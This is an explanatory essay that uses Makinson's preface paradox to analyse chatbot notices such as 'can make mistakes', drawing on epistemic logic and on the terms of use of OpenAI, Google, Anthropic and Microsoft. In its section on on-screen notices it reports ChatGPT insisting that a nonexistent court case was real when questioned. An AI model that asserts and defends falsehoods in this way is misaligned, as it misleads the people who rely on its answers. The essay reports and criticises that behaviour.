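# The preface paradox and standing notices that AI answers may be wrong

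## What is the preface paradox, and what do the notices on AI answers say?

The preface paradox is a puzzle about rational belief. An author has checked every statement in their book and believes each one, but also believes the book contains at least one mistake, because even careful books usually do. Both attitudes look sensible, yet the beliefs cannot all be true. The logician D. C. Makinson named the puzzle and gave it its standard form in 1965.

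People who use AI chatbots now see a similar pairing of confident statements with a general admission of error. Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot when the next train leaves for York. It replies, "The next train leaves at 10.15", with no "probably" or "as far as I know". The foot of the screen carries a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. The same notice was there before the traveller asked anything, and it will be there under the next answer.

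The traveller has to decide whether to run for the 10.15. If the notice works like an author's preface, the answer may keep its full force while the admission applies to the chatbot's answers as a whole. Or the notice may weaken "the train leaves at 10.15" to something closer to "the train may leave at 10.15". Which reading is right affects what the traveller can reasonably believe, and whether anyone owes them an apology, or more, for a missed train.

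### Makinson's argument

*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) begins with a custom of academic publishing. Authors thank the people who helped them and then add that "any errors which remain are my sole responsibility". Read literally, this means that if there are errors, the author is responsible for them. An author who was certain that the book had no errors could write this without contradicting themselves. Makinson regarded accepting responsibility in this way as usually a social ritual.

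Some authors go further and admit that the errors exist. Makinson's example was the mathematician R. L. Wilder, who thanked colleagues and students in a 1952 textbook and wrote that "the errors and shortcomings to be found herein are not their fault", treating the errors as a fact. Makinson thought that such admissions were often sincere, and only this stronger kind produces the paradox. For the puzzle, then, a preface statement is an author's admission that at least one claim in the book is false, without saying which.

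The argument itself is short. Call the statements in the book s₁, s₂, and so on up to sₙ. The author believes each of them. The author has also written earlier books, and readers and reviewers sent in corrections. Every statement they corrected was one that the author had believed at the time of writing. That is good evidence that the latest book also contains errors which nobody has found yet, so the author concludes that not everything in it is true. Makinson called this "eminently rational", since the author has learnt from experience. But "not everything in this book is true" means that at least one of s₁ to sₙ is false, or in logical notation:

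¬(s₁ & s₂ & … & sₙ)

The author therefore holds n + 1 beliefs that cannot all be true. We can see why from a book with only two statements. Either both statements are true, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. The preface statement is false in the first case. It is true in the other three, but in each of those at least one statement in the body of the book is false. So no case makes all three beliefs true. A longer book has many more cases (up to 2ⁿ), but the body is wholly true in only one, and the preface statement is false in that case. Adding chapters makes the admission more plausible but does not remove the inconsistency.

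The inconsistency is odd because the author does not believe any statement together with its direct denial. If the statements in the body are logically independent of one another, removing any one of the n + 1 beliefs leaves a set that could all be true. For instance, if the author gives up s₇, then s₇ can be the error to which the preface refers. But nothing marks s₇ as the error, and an author who rechecked it would find the same good reasons for believing it as before. Giving up the preface statement would also restore consistency, but it would mean ignoring all those letters from readers.

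Makinson added a case that involves no book. A philosopher who declares that all his present philosophical views are correct would strike us as rash, while one who expects some of them to turn out wrong is, in Makinson's words, "simply being sensible and honest". So the puzzle applies to anyone who has many opinions and remembers having been mistaken. Makinson considered it a paradox because it conflicted with a principle that philosophers commonly took for granted, that nobody can rationally hold logically incompatible beliefs. The book's author does so knowingly. Makinson tentatively replied that each belief is rational although the whole collection is not, but there are competing replies.

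Makinson also distinguished his puzzle from an older one. In 1956 A. M. MacIver had discussed a person who believes that there is a train at 10.15 a.m. and adds "but I could be wrong". The doubt there concerns a single belief, and the difficulty comes from words like "could", "may" and "perhaps". The author in Makinson's puzzle needs no such words, because the preface states outright that there are errors. An analysis of "may" that solved MacIver's puzzle would therefore leave Makinson's unsolved. The difference matters for AI services because their short notices usually use the verb "can".

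### Assertions, hedges and standing notices

Makinson wrote mainly about belief. The traveller's question is also about speech, and for that some further vocabulary is useful.

An assertion is a speech act that presents something as true. A station clerk makes one by telling a passenger "The train leaves at 10.15", but not by asking "Isn't there one at 10.15?" The speaker takes on an assertoric commitment, which is a commitment to defend the claim if challenged, to withdraw it if it proves false, and to answer for others' reliance on it. The clerk should be able to point to the timetable if the passenger doubts the claim, and should take the claim back if the timetable has changed. A passenger who misses the train by relying on the clerk's word has a complaint against the clerk, which would be much weaker if the clerk had only been guessing aloud.

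Credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A clerk who has just looked at the departure board might have a credence of 0.99 that the train leaves at 10.15, while a passenger who half remembers last month's journey might have 0.6. Either could say "It leaves at 10.15", and a stranger could not tell from the words alone how confident the speaker was.

Speakers can close that gap with a hedge, which is a qualification attached to one particular claim, as in "I think it leaves at 10.15". The speaker signals a lower credence, and the listener learns which claim to check. A standing notice is a general statement, which a company shows with an AI service, that the service's answers can be wrong. It doesn't single out any answer, so the traveller would see the same notice under a train time and under the answer to two plus two.

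People disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is an assertion, and if so whose, but it very often has the form of one. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* includes made-up examples of wrong replies. In one, a student asks how many short-answer questions are on this year's AP US History exam, an American high-school test, and the reply is "There are 4 short-answer questions." OpenAI explains that exam formats change, and that a model whose training data predates the change might confidently give the old number. A train time can go wrong in the same way. In another example, the reply recommends two hours with flashcards every night as a method that "works for everyone". Neither reply is hedged. OpenAI warns on its help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* that "Confidence isn't reliability". A ChatGPT user therefore cannot take the lack of a hedge as a sign that an answer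 is dependable.

### The notices on the screen

The notices that users are most likely to see are a sentence or two long. Conversations with Gemini, Google's chatbot, carry a persistent footnote, which BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* quotes as "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it." ChatGPT has a nearly identical notice, which Inside Telecom's 2025 article *How to Correct ChatGPT When It's Wrong* quotes as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

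In May 2023, OpenAI used different wording in ChatGPT's footer, warning that the system "may produce inaccurate information". The programmer Simon Willison called that phrase "a massive understatement" when writing about an exchange in which ChatGPT had said that a nonexistent court case was real and could be found on the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis. He argued that doubling down on a falsehood when questioned is different from making an occasional mistake. He doubted that a single sentence in a footer could prepare people for that behavior, and proposed tips inside the conversation instead.

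Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates for some searches, have no chat box, so their notice appears with the summary. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* (November 2025) mentions a small "Check important info" notice from April and describes a much larger one that Google was then testing at the bottom of the summary. The larger one had the words "Double-check important information", a suggestion to look in multiple places, and a "Learn more" button. This notice is closer to a single answer than a line under a chat box is, but it does not hedge that answer, since its wording stays the same whatever the answer says.

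Microsoft describes the notices in its assistant, Copilot, without giving their exact wording. In a transparency note of 10 November on the version for individuals, Microsoft (2026) states that it reminds users, both on the screen and in its published documentation, that Copilot can make mistakes. People who stay in one conversation for a long time may also get a reminder to take a break. These and similar disclosures are meant to minimise overreliance, which the note describes as people acting on AI answers that are wrong. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do* presents the disclaimer in Gemini, a competing assistant, as a technique that could foster appropriate reliance. The same page cautions that such measures "can backfire" and advises designers to test them with actual users.

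Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that OpenAI would keep advising users to double-check answers until ChatGPT was "provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains", according to the Free Press Journal. The newspaper reported that the model at the time, GPT-5, released in 2025, still gave incorrect responses about 10 per cent of the time. OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since then, but Turley's condition is demanding.

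### Behind a click

Users who follow a link or search a support site find longer statements, some of them stronger. Google's undated help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* has "AI responses may include mistakes" near the top. Further down, under an explanation of how the feature works, Google writes that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes". Google also uses "can" in Gemini's footnote but writes "Gemini will make mistakes" in its *Gemini Apps FAQ*. The statements with "will" are much closer to Wilder's preface, although predicting that a service will make mistakes is not quite the same as reporting errors in a finished book.

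Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, also undated, uses a milder verb and is more specific about the danger. It tells users that the chatbot Claude "can occasionally produce responses that are incorrect or misleading", and mentions quotations that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. Anthropic advises users not to treat Claude as "a singular source of truth" and to scrutinise any high-stakes advice carefully.

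One help page, Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, tells users that Gemini's responses do not represent Google's views and "should not be attributed to Google". No author would put that in a preface. Wilder admitted to errors in statements that were plainly his own, while Google admits that Gemini's statements may be wrong and also declines to be their author. The fact that the statements may be wrong does not imply that Google is not their author.

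### In the terms of use

The companies' terms of use are contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January and apply to individual users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where OpenAI has separate terms. Like the notices, they state that output "may not always be accurate". They also require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it, and not to rely on it as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. The traveller has therefore formally agreed to check the train time elsewhere.

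The terms also set out who bears the loss if the traveller does not check. Any use of output is at the user's "sole risk", and OpenAI gives no warranty that the service will be accurate or free of error. It excludes liability for indirect and consequential losses, and caps its total liability at $100 or what the user paid for the service in the twelve months before the claim arose, whichever is greater. For someone on the free version, the cap is $100. OpenAI states that all of this applies only as far as the law allows. It thus shifts as much responsibility for errors as it can to the reader, unlike Makinson's polite author, who claims sole responsibility for them.

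Claude's terms contain at least one similar clause, about the tasks Claude carries out for a user. ConductAtlas, a site that monitors such documents, quotes it: "Actions may not be error free or operate as you intended."

Microsoft went furthest. Its Copilot terms (Microsoft, 2025), effective from 24 October 2025, say that Copilot "tries to give you good answers, but it can make mistakes", and ask users to check information before they act on it. Much further down, a list of disclosures and warnings includes the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." The same item tells users not to rely on Copilot for important advice and to use it at their own risk. Microsoft also declines to make "any warranty or representation of any kind" about the product. Taken literally, the entertainment clause implies that Copilot is not meant to inform people, whereas a service that "can make mistakes"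 may still be meant to inform them.

Hardly anyone took the clause literally, including Microsoft. After users noticed it in spring 2026, the company told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot was meant for all kinds of use. ITPro reported that Microsoft also confirmed the wording needed an update. Microsoft (2026) has since revised its general Services Agreement, effective 30 September. Its summary of the changes mentions a new name for the Copilot section and a clearer statement of which versions it covers, but no new wording about mistakes. Microsoft's transparency note, published that November, lists research, shopping, and drafting and sending email among Copilot's common uses.

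## Is "can make mistakes" the same admission that an author makes?

Taken literally, "can make mistakes" is a weaker admission than the author's. Makinson's author believes that the book contains an error, and that belief is false if everything in the book is true. A company that says its chatbot can make mistakes could be right even if the chatbot never made one. But the two admissions are closer if we consider what people usually mean by "can" and what anyone knows about how often the chatbot is wrong.

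### Three readings of "some answers may be wrong"

Let a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be the chatbot's answers, and let ◇ mean "it is possible, as far as we know, that". A user who takes the notice to mean "some answers may be wrong" could understand that in any of three ways.

| Reading | In symbols | Could every answer still be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Some answers are wrong | ¬(a₁ & a₂ & … & aₙ) | No |
| Possibly some answers are wrong | ◇¬(a₁ & a₂ & … & aₙ) | Yes |
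| Each answer might be wrong | ◇¬a₁ & ◇¬a₂ & … & ◇¬aₙ | Yes |

Read as "Some answers are wrong", the notice has the same form as the preface statement, and only this reading recreates Makinson's paradox. A user who believes it, and also believes each of the n answers, has n + 1 beliefs that cannot all be true. "Possibly some answers are wrong" causes no such conflict. A user who has received three true answers to three questions may still be unable to rule out a mistake.

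"Each answer might be wrong" is a stronger claim than "possibly some answers are wrong". Suppose an AI gives a user a train time and also says that two and two make four. The train time might be wrong, so possibly some answer is wrong. But the user knows that the sum is right, so it is false that each answer might be wrong. Even if every answer might be wrong, all of them may be right, just as all ten guests may come to a dinner although each might cancel.

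Authors can weaken their admission in a similar way. *Logic of the Preface Paradox* (2008) considers an author who merely hopes that the book is free of errors and adds that it "nevertheless probably contains at least some errors". That removes the inconsistency, but the paper rejects this solution. A careful author might really believe that the book has no errors and still rationally believe that there might be some. A chatbot that gives unhedged answers above a notice that it "can make mistakes" is in much the same position.

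A known error rate leads from the weaker readings to the strong one. Suppose a company checks 1,000 of its chatbot's past answers and finds ten wrong. For those 1,000, "some answers are wrong" is now an established fact. For answers that nobody has checked, the rate gives only a probability. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, and one error makes another no more or less likely, then the probability that at least one of n answers is wrong is

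1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each answer independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 63 per cent in 100 answers and over 99 per cent in 500. Anyone who accepts the 1 per cent figure therefore has good reason to think that some of the 500 are wrong, whatever verb the company's notice uses. Makinson's author reasoned in much the same way, concluding from errors found in earlier books that the latest one contained errors too.

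The calculation depends on errors being independent. Suppose all 500 answers came from a single timetable with a 1 per cent chance of being out of date, and an outdated timetable would make every answer wrong. Then the chance of at least one error would be only 1 per cent. The expected number of errors is five in both cases, but here either all 500 answers would be wrong or none would. So the same error rate supports "some answers are wrong" much better for a long run of varied questions than for one about a single thing.

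### What "can" usually means

The short notices mostly use "can" rather than "may", which affects what they admit. *Sporadic aspect as a pragmatic enrichment of dynamic root modality* (Barbet and de Saussure, 2012) discusses sentences such as "Lions can be dangerous". People ordinarily take this to mean that some lions are dangerous, or that lions sometimes are, not that the speaker is unsure about lions.

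The linguist R. Lakoff noticed that past cases affect the truth of "can" and "may" sentences differently. If a man called Jean has never been odious, "Jean can be odious" is false, but "Jean may be odious" can still be true, because it means only that the speaker hasn't ruled it out. By this test, "Gemini can make mistakes" would be false if Gemini had never made one.

Barbet and de Saussure also explain how listeners get from "can" to "sometimes". A bare statement of capacity is usually too obvious to be worth making, so listeners look for a more informative meaning. This seems to fit the notices well. Almost any source of information can be wrong, so a user who assumes that Google had some reason to mention it will conclude that Gemini does make mistakes from time to time. Read this way, "can make mistakes" is fairly close to Wilder's preface, in which the errors were a fact.

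A reviewer of Barbet and de Saussure's paper disagreed with Lakoff's test and suggested that a "can" sentence might be true of a group even if no member had ever behaved that way. If so, a company could truthfully display the "can make mistakes" notice on the day it launched a chatbot, before anyone had asked it a question. Barbet and de Saussure thought English speakers would more naturally use "could" for behavior that had never occurred.

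The traveller learns little about the York train even from "sometimes". Barbet and de Saussure, following the linguist Kleiber, point out that nobody can work out from "Welshmen can be tall" whether the next Welshman they meet will be tall. "Can make mistakes" is thus a fairly strong claim about the chatbot but a very weak one about the 10.15. Google's help page for AI Overviews uses "may include mistakes", which is easier to read as doubt about the text in front of the reader. French has one verb, *pouvoir*, for both meanings, so a French reader would have to rely on context to tell them apart.

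### MacIver's train

If the notice means that each answer might be wrong, the traveller faces MacIver's older puzzle about someone who believes there is a train at 10.15 but adds "I could be wrong". As Makinson summarises it, we sometimes want to say such things, yet one can argue that nobody could be in the state of mind they express, since the speaker seems to settle a question and leave it open at the same time.

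MacIver's sentence now looks like the milder case. Beddor and Goldstein (2018), in *Believing Epistemic Contradictions*, find nothing odd about "I believe the movie starts at 7, but I might be mistaken". Without "I believe", such a sentence sounds like a contradiction, as in "The train leaves at 10.15 and it might not leave at 10.15". Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, called sentences of this kind epistemic contradictions, because "might" concerns what someone's knowledge or evidence leaves open. An unhedged chatbot answer has no "I believe" in it, so the version that sounds contradictory is the relevant one here.

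A natural explanation is that people who assert something present themselves as knowing it. Adding "it might not" would then be like saying "It is raining and I do not know that it is raining", an example of Moore's paradox. That sentence could easily be true, although nobody could sensibly assert it.

Yalcin showed that this explanation is incomplete. "Suppose it is raining and I do not know that it is raining" is a clear request, because supposing something doesn't require claiming to know it. Yet "Suppose it is raining and it might not be raining" is still baffling. If "it is not raining" and "it might be raining" are compatible, we should be able to suppose both together. But if they are incompatible, then by ordinary logic "it might be raining" implies "it is raining", which is absurd.

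Yalcin's own solution, which Marushak sets out in detail in *Fallibilism and Consequence*, is to assess "might" against a body of information, which we can picture as the set of situations it leaves open. Suppose the traveller's information leaves open three: the train leaves at 10.15 from platform 1, at 10.15 from platform 2, or at 10.25. "It might not leave at 10.15" fits this set because the train leaves at 10.25 in one of the situations. Accepting "It leaves at 10.15" removes that situation, and then "it might not" no longer fits. No set containing any situations fits both sentences.

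Philosophers have not settled on this solution, partly because it departs from classical logic. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Embedding Epistemic Modals*, explain the same examples while keeping the orthodox view that "might" describes what some person or group knows. Incurvati and Schloeder (2019) keep classical logic by connecting "might" with a separate speech act they call weak assertion. Mandelkern (2025) argues for a dynamic treatment, in which sentences change the information used to interpret later sentences, but also discusses drawbacks of the classic version.

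A parallel dispute concerns sentences like "I know that it leaves at 10.15, but it is possible that it doesn't". In 2005 the philosopher Jason Stanley argued that such sentences sound bad because their two halves contradict each other. In *Clarity about Concessive Knowledge Attributions*, Dougherty and Rysiew reply that both halves can be true, because our evidence for what we know rarely excludes every chance of error. On their view, the sentence sounds wrong because people don't usually mention a possibility without a particular reason to take it seriously. If a station clerk said this, a passenger would want to know what the clerk had heard about the train.

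### When the doubt is in a footer

On the screen, the answer says "The next train leaves at 10.15" and the notice below it says that the AI can make mistakes. Dougherty and Rysiew's account best explains why this looks normal. The same notice appears under the sum of two and two, so the traveller has no reason to think that anyone at Google has heard something about the York train, which is the suggestion that made the clerk sound odd. Dougherty and Rysiew accept that a speaker can properly assert something and add that it may be wrong, if the setting makes clear that they mean only that error is possible. They do not discuss notices, but a notice that never changes seems to provide such a setting. However, it doesn't help the traveller judge this particular answer.

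Beddor and Goldstein show how the traveller could accept both parts. In their example, a burglar named Ari has watched a house for hours and has a credence of 0.8 that it is empty. They suppose that belief requires a credence above 0.75, so Ari believes that the house is empty. She has not ruled out that somebody is at home, so she also believes that it might not be empty. But she cannot coherently believe the single claim that the house is empty and might not be, because accepting the first half would rule out every situation in which somebody is at home. Likewise, the traveller can believe the answer that the train leaves at 10.15 and also believe the footer's warning that the chatbot might be wrong about it, even though the two would conflict if combined into a single claim.

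Beddor and Goldstein connect this with the preface paradox. Both cases count against the conjunction principle, the rule that anyone who can rationally believe each of several claims can rationally believe them all together. The cases differ in that Makinson's author is certain to have at least one false belief, while neither of Ari's beliefs has to be mistaken if the house is empty.

Worsnip (2015), in *Possibly False Knowledge*, makes it harder to say whether the footer is harmless. On his account, asserting something narrows the range of situations that "possible" covers in the rest of the conversation. That is why it sounds bad to say that it's 6pm but that the clock could be broken, so possibly it isn't. He compares this to describing a table. Someone can truly call the table flat, or truly mention the small kinks in its surface, but mentioning the kinks raises the standard for flatness,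 so the two remarks don't go together.

Worsnip thinks that reversing the order does not usually help unless something happens in between. In one of his examples, the doorbell rings and someone says it might not be the pizza delivery man. They then open the door, see him, and say that it is. Nobody would accuse them of contradicting themselves.

A footer is on the screen both before and after the answer, so it could resemble either case. If the notice is a warning given before the chatbot looks up the timetable, the exchange is like opening the door. If the company in effect repeats the notice under each answer, it is more like the remark about the clock. But if "can" means "sometimes", neither comparison quite fits, because a statement about the chatbot's record does not make it uncertain again when this train leaves.

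The footer would do more damage on David Lewis's account of knowledge. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* explains, Lewis held that we can truly say we know something only if our evidence rules out every possibility of error except those we are properly ignoring, and that mentioning a possibility stops us from ignoring it. A traveller who noticed the footer might then be unable to say truly "I know it leaves at 10.15", even though the evidence for that time was as good as before. Worsnip argues, against the usual view, that people can know things that are possibly false for them. Marushak replies that the argument assumes classical logic for words like "might", which is part of what is in dispute.

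A better reason to doubt that the notice means "each answer might be wrong" comes from Ian Hacking's example of a salvage crew looking for a wreck, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. The mate misreads an old log and says that the ship may be in a certain bay. The log actually shows that the ship went down at least thirty miles further south, though nobody realizes this at the time. Hacking judged that the mate had said something false, because a more careful reading of the log would have ruled out the bay.

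Suppose the traveller checks the official timetable and finds that the train does leave at 10.15. The traveller can no longer say that the answer might be wrong, but the notice on the screen is still true. The simpler reading is that the notice describes the chatbot, which can still make mistakes after one train time has been checked. The notice would also still be true if it described only what the company knows, since the traveller's check has not changed that.

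### A finished book and a growing set of answers

Readers of a book have all its statements in front of them, so they know what the preface statement covers. A company puts up its notice before most of the answers exist, and every question adds another answer. "Some answers are wrong" therefore has no definite meaning until we decide which answers to count.

If we count every answer to every user, the claim is almost certainly true. But nobody has read and believed all those answers, so the claim doesn't make anyone's beliefs inconsistent. If we count only the traveller's answers, the claim may well be false. With five independent answers and an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that at least one is wrong is just under 5 per cent, so the traveller can believe all five without having good reason to think that some are wrong. Someone who sees the same notice but has collected 500 varied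 answers and believes each of them does face the paradox, much as Makinson's author does.

Google's statement that Gemini "will make mistakes" could be true even if every answer so far were correct, since all the mistakes might come later. Makinson's philosopher said that some of his "present philosophical beliefs" would turn out to be incorrect. The word "present" makes his beliefs inconsistent. If he had said only that he would hold some mistaken views during his life, all his present ones could still have been true.

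We can also sometimes prove that a large set of answers contains an error without knowing the error rate. Suppose at ten o'clock the chatbot tells one user that the next train to York leaves at 10.15, and tells another at the same station that it leaves at 10.20. At least one of those answers is false. An author whose chapters contradicted each other in this way could find the conflict by rereading the book, but each user has seen only one of the two answers.

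### Claiming the errors and asking for a check

Authors who mention errors in a preface usually take responsibility for them, while AI companies use the notice to ask users to check the answers. Joshua Gans, who helped to design an AI teaching assistant called All Day TA, believes that his own books are reliable despite occasional mistakes, and writes, "I don't pass off responsibility for those mistakes". He sums up the AI companies' disclaimer as "don't blame us if this isn't reliable", but admits that, unlike them, he is not in legal peril.

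The logical difference between the two admissions matters more for what to believe, while the difference over responsibility matters more for what is owed when something goes wrong. Imagine two printed timetables. One says, "This timetable contains errors, and we will compensate anyone who misses a train because of them." The other says, "This timetable may contain errors. Please check with staff." The first makes the stronger admission, and a passenger deciding whether to trust the 10.15 should take account of that. But after an error has made the passenger miss the train, the promise of compensation matters more. If we swapped the promise and the request, a passenger misled by the second timetable would be the one with a claim against the company, even though that timetable says only that it may contain errors.

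The request to check cannot produce a preface paradox by itself. "Double-check it" is neither true nor false, so it cannot be inconsistent with any answer. A clerk can say "It leaves at 10.15, but do look at the board" without retracting the departure time. Such a request would not resolve the paradox either, because Makinson's author could ask readers to check every page and still hold n + 1 incompatible beliefs.

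The request to check mainly affects one part of assertoric commitment. A speaker who makes it tries to avoid being held responsible when people rely on the claim without checking, but has not refused to defend the claim, or to withdraw it if it proves false. An author who accepts "sole responsibility" seems to do the opposite, although the contrast may be smaller in practice. Makinson thought the phrase was usually a ritual, and few readers seek compensation from an author for losses caused by an error.

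Companies can also divide the work of handling mistakes differently. Gans says that All Day TA's designers could not promise professors an assistant that never made things up. They explained what they were aiming for, let professors decide whether to accept the small risk, and gave them an easy way to correct mistakes. Professors still had to make the corrections, but these could improve later answers, whereas a traveller who privately checks a train time helps nobody else.

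Gans complains that the usual notices don't explain how to check an answer. People can search Google, which is also unreliable, consult their own intuition, or ask someone who seems likely to know. He thinks the early warnings also gave people no way to be wary of wrong answers without disbelieving some of the right ones. For the traveller, the obvious check is the official timetable, which would have given the train's time without the chatbot.

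## Can it be rational to stand by every claim while admitting that some are false?

The most common answer among philosophers is yes, as long as we give up the conjunction principle. Others keep that principle and deny either that a rational author believes the preface statement or that the author believes every claim in the book.

Lissia and Sprenger (2024), in *The Epistemic and the Deontic Preface Paradox*, trace the conflict to three principles. We should believe a claim when our evidence for it is strong enough. If we rationally believe two claims, we may rationally believe them together. And nobody can rationally believe a contradiction. An author with good evidence for every claim, and good evidence that some claim is false, cannot follow all three. A few philosophers would drop the ban on contradictions, but Lissia and Sprenger think dropping it is easier to defend for liar-type sentences,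 such as "This sentence is false", than for a historian's claim that a document is a fake. Most of the dispute therefore concerns the first two principles.

It helps to test the answers on a speaker who certainly has beliefs. Suppose a station clerk looks up and gives out 500 train times in a day without hedging any of them. After reading the complaints file, the clerk wrote a sign that hangs over the desk and reads, "Some of the times given at this desk today are wrong." The clerk believes both the sign and each of the 500 times.

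### Rational beliefs in an irrational set

Makinson replied that "rational" is ambiguous. We call single beliefs rational, but we also call a person's whole position on a subject rational, which is higher praise. The preface example shows that each of the author's n + 1 beliefs is rational. Makinson thought it looks paradoxical only because we take it to show that the whole set is rational too.

He admitted that this had a "perhaps unwelcome" consequence. If the set is not rational, an author who wants a rational set must change some of its beliefs, even though nothing is wrong with any of them. In *The preface paradox dissolved* (1987), John N. Williams writes that the author seems to have "a duty to relinquish what he has a right to keep".

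Dropping any one claim would restore consistency, but in a long book with few errors, that claim is probably true. If it is, the author would give up a true claim and leave the mistake in print.

John MacFarlane has suggested that the author should collect more evidence until they give up one of the beliefs. Lissia and Sprenger object that there may be no more evidence to collect, for instance if a historian has already read every surviving source. Makinson later became more tolerant of inconsistent beliefs. In *Logical Questions behind the Lottery and Preface Paradoxes*, he treats the possibility that such beliefs are rational as one of the paradox's lessons, and proposes criteria for when someone may reasonably keep them.

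On Makinson's 1965 view, the clerk is right to believe each train time and also the sign. Something in the clerk's overall position ought to change, but that gives a passenger no reason to doubt the 10.15 in particular.

### Giving up the conjunction principle

Henry Kyburg, Richard Foley and David Christensen all reject the conjunction principle, so the author can keep every belief. The usual argument for rejecting it starts from the threshold view, also called the Lockean thesis, which holds that a person rationally believes a claim if and only if their credence in it is above a certain threshold. That threshold can be any value from 0.5 up to but not including 1. Ari the burglar followed a rule of this kind when he believed, at a credence of 0.8, that the house was empty.

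Suppose that the clerk's threshold for belief is 0.95, that the clerk has a credence of 0.99 in each train time, and that errors are independent. The clerk then believes each of the 500 times and also believes the sign, since at least one time is almost certainly wrong. The conjunction principle fails with as few as six train times, because the small risks of error add up. The clerk's credence that all six are right is about 0.94, which is too low for belief.

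Kyburg's lottery paradox, from 1961, makes the same point without a fallible author. A lottery has 1,000 tickets, and exactly one will win. Your credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so by most thresholds for belief, you believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket. If you could combine these beliefs, you would believe that all the tickets will lose, while knowing that one will win. If the threshold were raised to 0.9999, a larger lottery would produce the same paradox. A threshold of 1 would stop it, but nobody could then believe anything even slightly uncertain, such as a train time.

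Cevolani (2017), in *Fallibilism, verisimilitude, and the Preface Paradox*, quotes Foley's remark that the lottery and preface paradoxes create "a pincer movement" on the threshold view. If we keep the conjunction principle, the lottery suggests that a high credence is not enough for belief, and the preface suggests that it isn't necessary either, since the author ends up believing the whole book despite having a credence near zero in it. Neither argument works without the conjunction principle.

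The difficulty with this view is that it allows people to knowingly hold beliefs that cannot all be true. Littlejohn (2024) defends this for at least one important notion of belief. Williams (2018), in *Once you think you're wrong, you must be right*, argues that rationality sometimes requires it. He contrasts such beliefs with a flat contradiction. If the clerk believed both that the train leaves at 10.15 and that it doesn't, exactly one belief would be true, and any evidence for one would be evidence against the other. The clerk's 501 beliefs, including the one stated on the sign, cannot all be true, but 500 of them could be.

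Evidence that some of the train times are wrong also need not be good evidence against any particular one. If it were strong enough to make the clerk stop believing the 10.15 time, it would be equally strong against the other 499, and the clerk would have to stop believing them all. Williams thinks the clerk can't be required to do this when most of the times may well be true.

He adds that people may be unable to believe a very long conjunction. A child who has forgotten the shopping list may remember each item on seeing it in the shop and still be unable to recite the list. This is a problem for Makinson's example, because an author may not be able to hold a whole book in mind even to deny it. Williams therefore prefers the simpler belief "At least one of my other beliefs is false". He also considers "At least one of my beliefs, including this one, is false", which must be true, because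 if it were false, all of the person's beliefs would be true, including that one.

The most serious objection is that dropping the conjunction principle does not go far enough. Lissia and Sprenger show that the paradox returns if we keep only modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "A" and "if A, then B" to "B". Take a book with three claims, C₁, C₂ and C₃. The preface statement says that they are not all true, which in classical logic is equivalent to:

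if C₁, then (if C₂, then not C₃)

The author believes this and believes C₁, so modus ponens gives "if C₂, then not C₃". The author also believes C₂, so a second modus ponens gives "not C₃". But the author believes C₃, and so now has two directly contradictory beliefs without ever having joined two claims with "and". If we had put the claims in a different order, the same reasoning would have given "not C₁" instead.

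Lissia and Sprenger propose restricting both rules rather than abandoning them. They reach this proposal through a parallel puzzle about obligations. Laura, a perfectionist historian, has a therapist who advises her to leave one deliberate mistake in her new book. It seems she ought to follow the advice. But each claim in the book is important, so for each one it also seems she ought to report it correctly. Laura can combine these obligations up to a point, but she should stop before they add up to an obligation to report every claim correctly, because she ought not to do that.

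Similarly, they let us join two beliefs only if we don't already disbelieve the result, and they restrict modus ponens in the same way. An author who thinks the three-claim book has at most one error can believe any two of its claims together, but not all three. The argument against C₃ then fails because its first step would combine C₁ with the claim that C₂ and C₃ are not both true, and the author already believes that both are.

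This keeps much of our ordinary reasoning, but it has drawbacks. An author who follows these rules must either believe or disbelieve every combination of claims in the book, and cannot suspend judgement. A high credence is still enough for belief, but it is no longer necessary. With a threshold of 0.9, someone could believe a combination to which they gave a credence of only 0.15. Lissia and Sprenger consider these drawbacks acceptable in exchange for more coherent beliefs. Someone planning a journey with five connections might disagree, because they could end up believing they will make every connection despite a considerable chance of missing one.

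The threshold view lets the clerk stand by both the 10.15 and the sign, and requires only that the clerk not vouch for all 500 times at once. A passenger whose plan depends on six of those times has less assurance than a passenger who needs only one.

### Does the author believe the preface?

Brian Kim would keep the conjunction principle and the requirement that rational beliefs be consistent, and he denies that the author may rationally believe the preface statement. In *This paper surely contains some errors*, he begins with how authors word their admissions. They say that a book "undoubtedly" contains errors or that there are "bound to be" some, but he thinks they do not say plainly "There are errors in this book".

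According to Kim, words like "surely" and "undoubtedly" can show what kind of support a claim has. Some languages mark this in their grammar. In Wintu, a language of northern California, a speaker can say "I am drunk" with a marker showing that other people have told him so. In the cases that interest Kim, "surely" indicates evidence that the speaker does not yet have.

Kim's example is Bill, a physics student, who tells Sue, "But surely quantum mechanics is false." Bill can't point to a result that the theory gets wrong, but he expects somebody to find one and hopes Sue will let the remark pass. If he had said "Quantum mechanics is false", she could have asked how he knew. Kim argues that this sort of evidence does not justify belief. We would not rely on Bill as an informant about quantum mechanics. No success of the theory could undermine his evidence either, because he has never said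 what it is. Kim thinks an author who writes that there are surely errors is in the same position.

One could object that corrections to earlier books already give the author evidence of errors in this one. Kim replies that if this evidence were good enough, the author could simply assert that the book contains errors, and that would sound wrong, like handing in a job application and saying "There are errors in the application". Perhaps the statement sounds wrong only because it suggests that the author knows where the errors are, in which case adding "but I don't know where" should fix it. Kim answers that Bill could add the same words, and would only be admitting that he lacked the relevant evidence.

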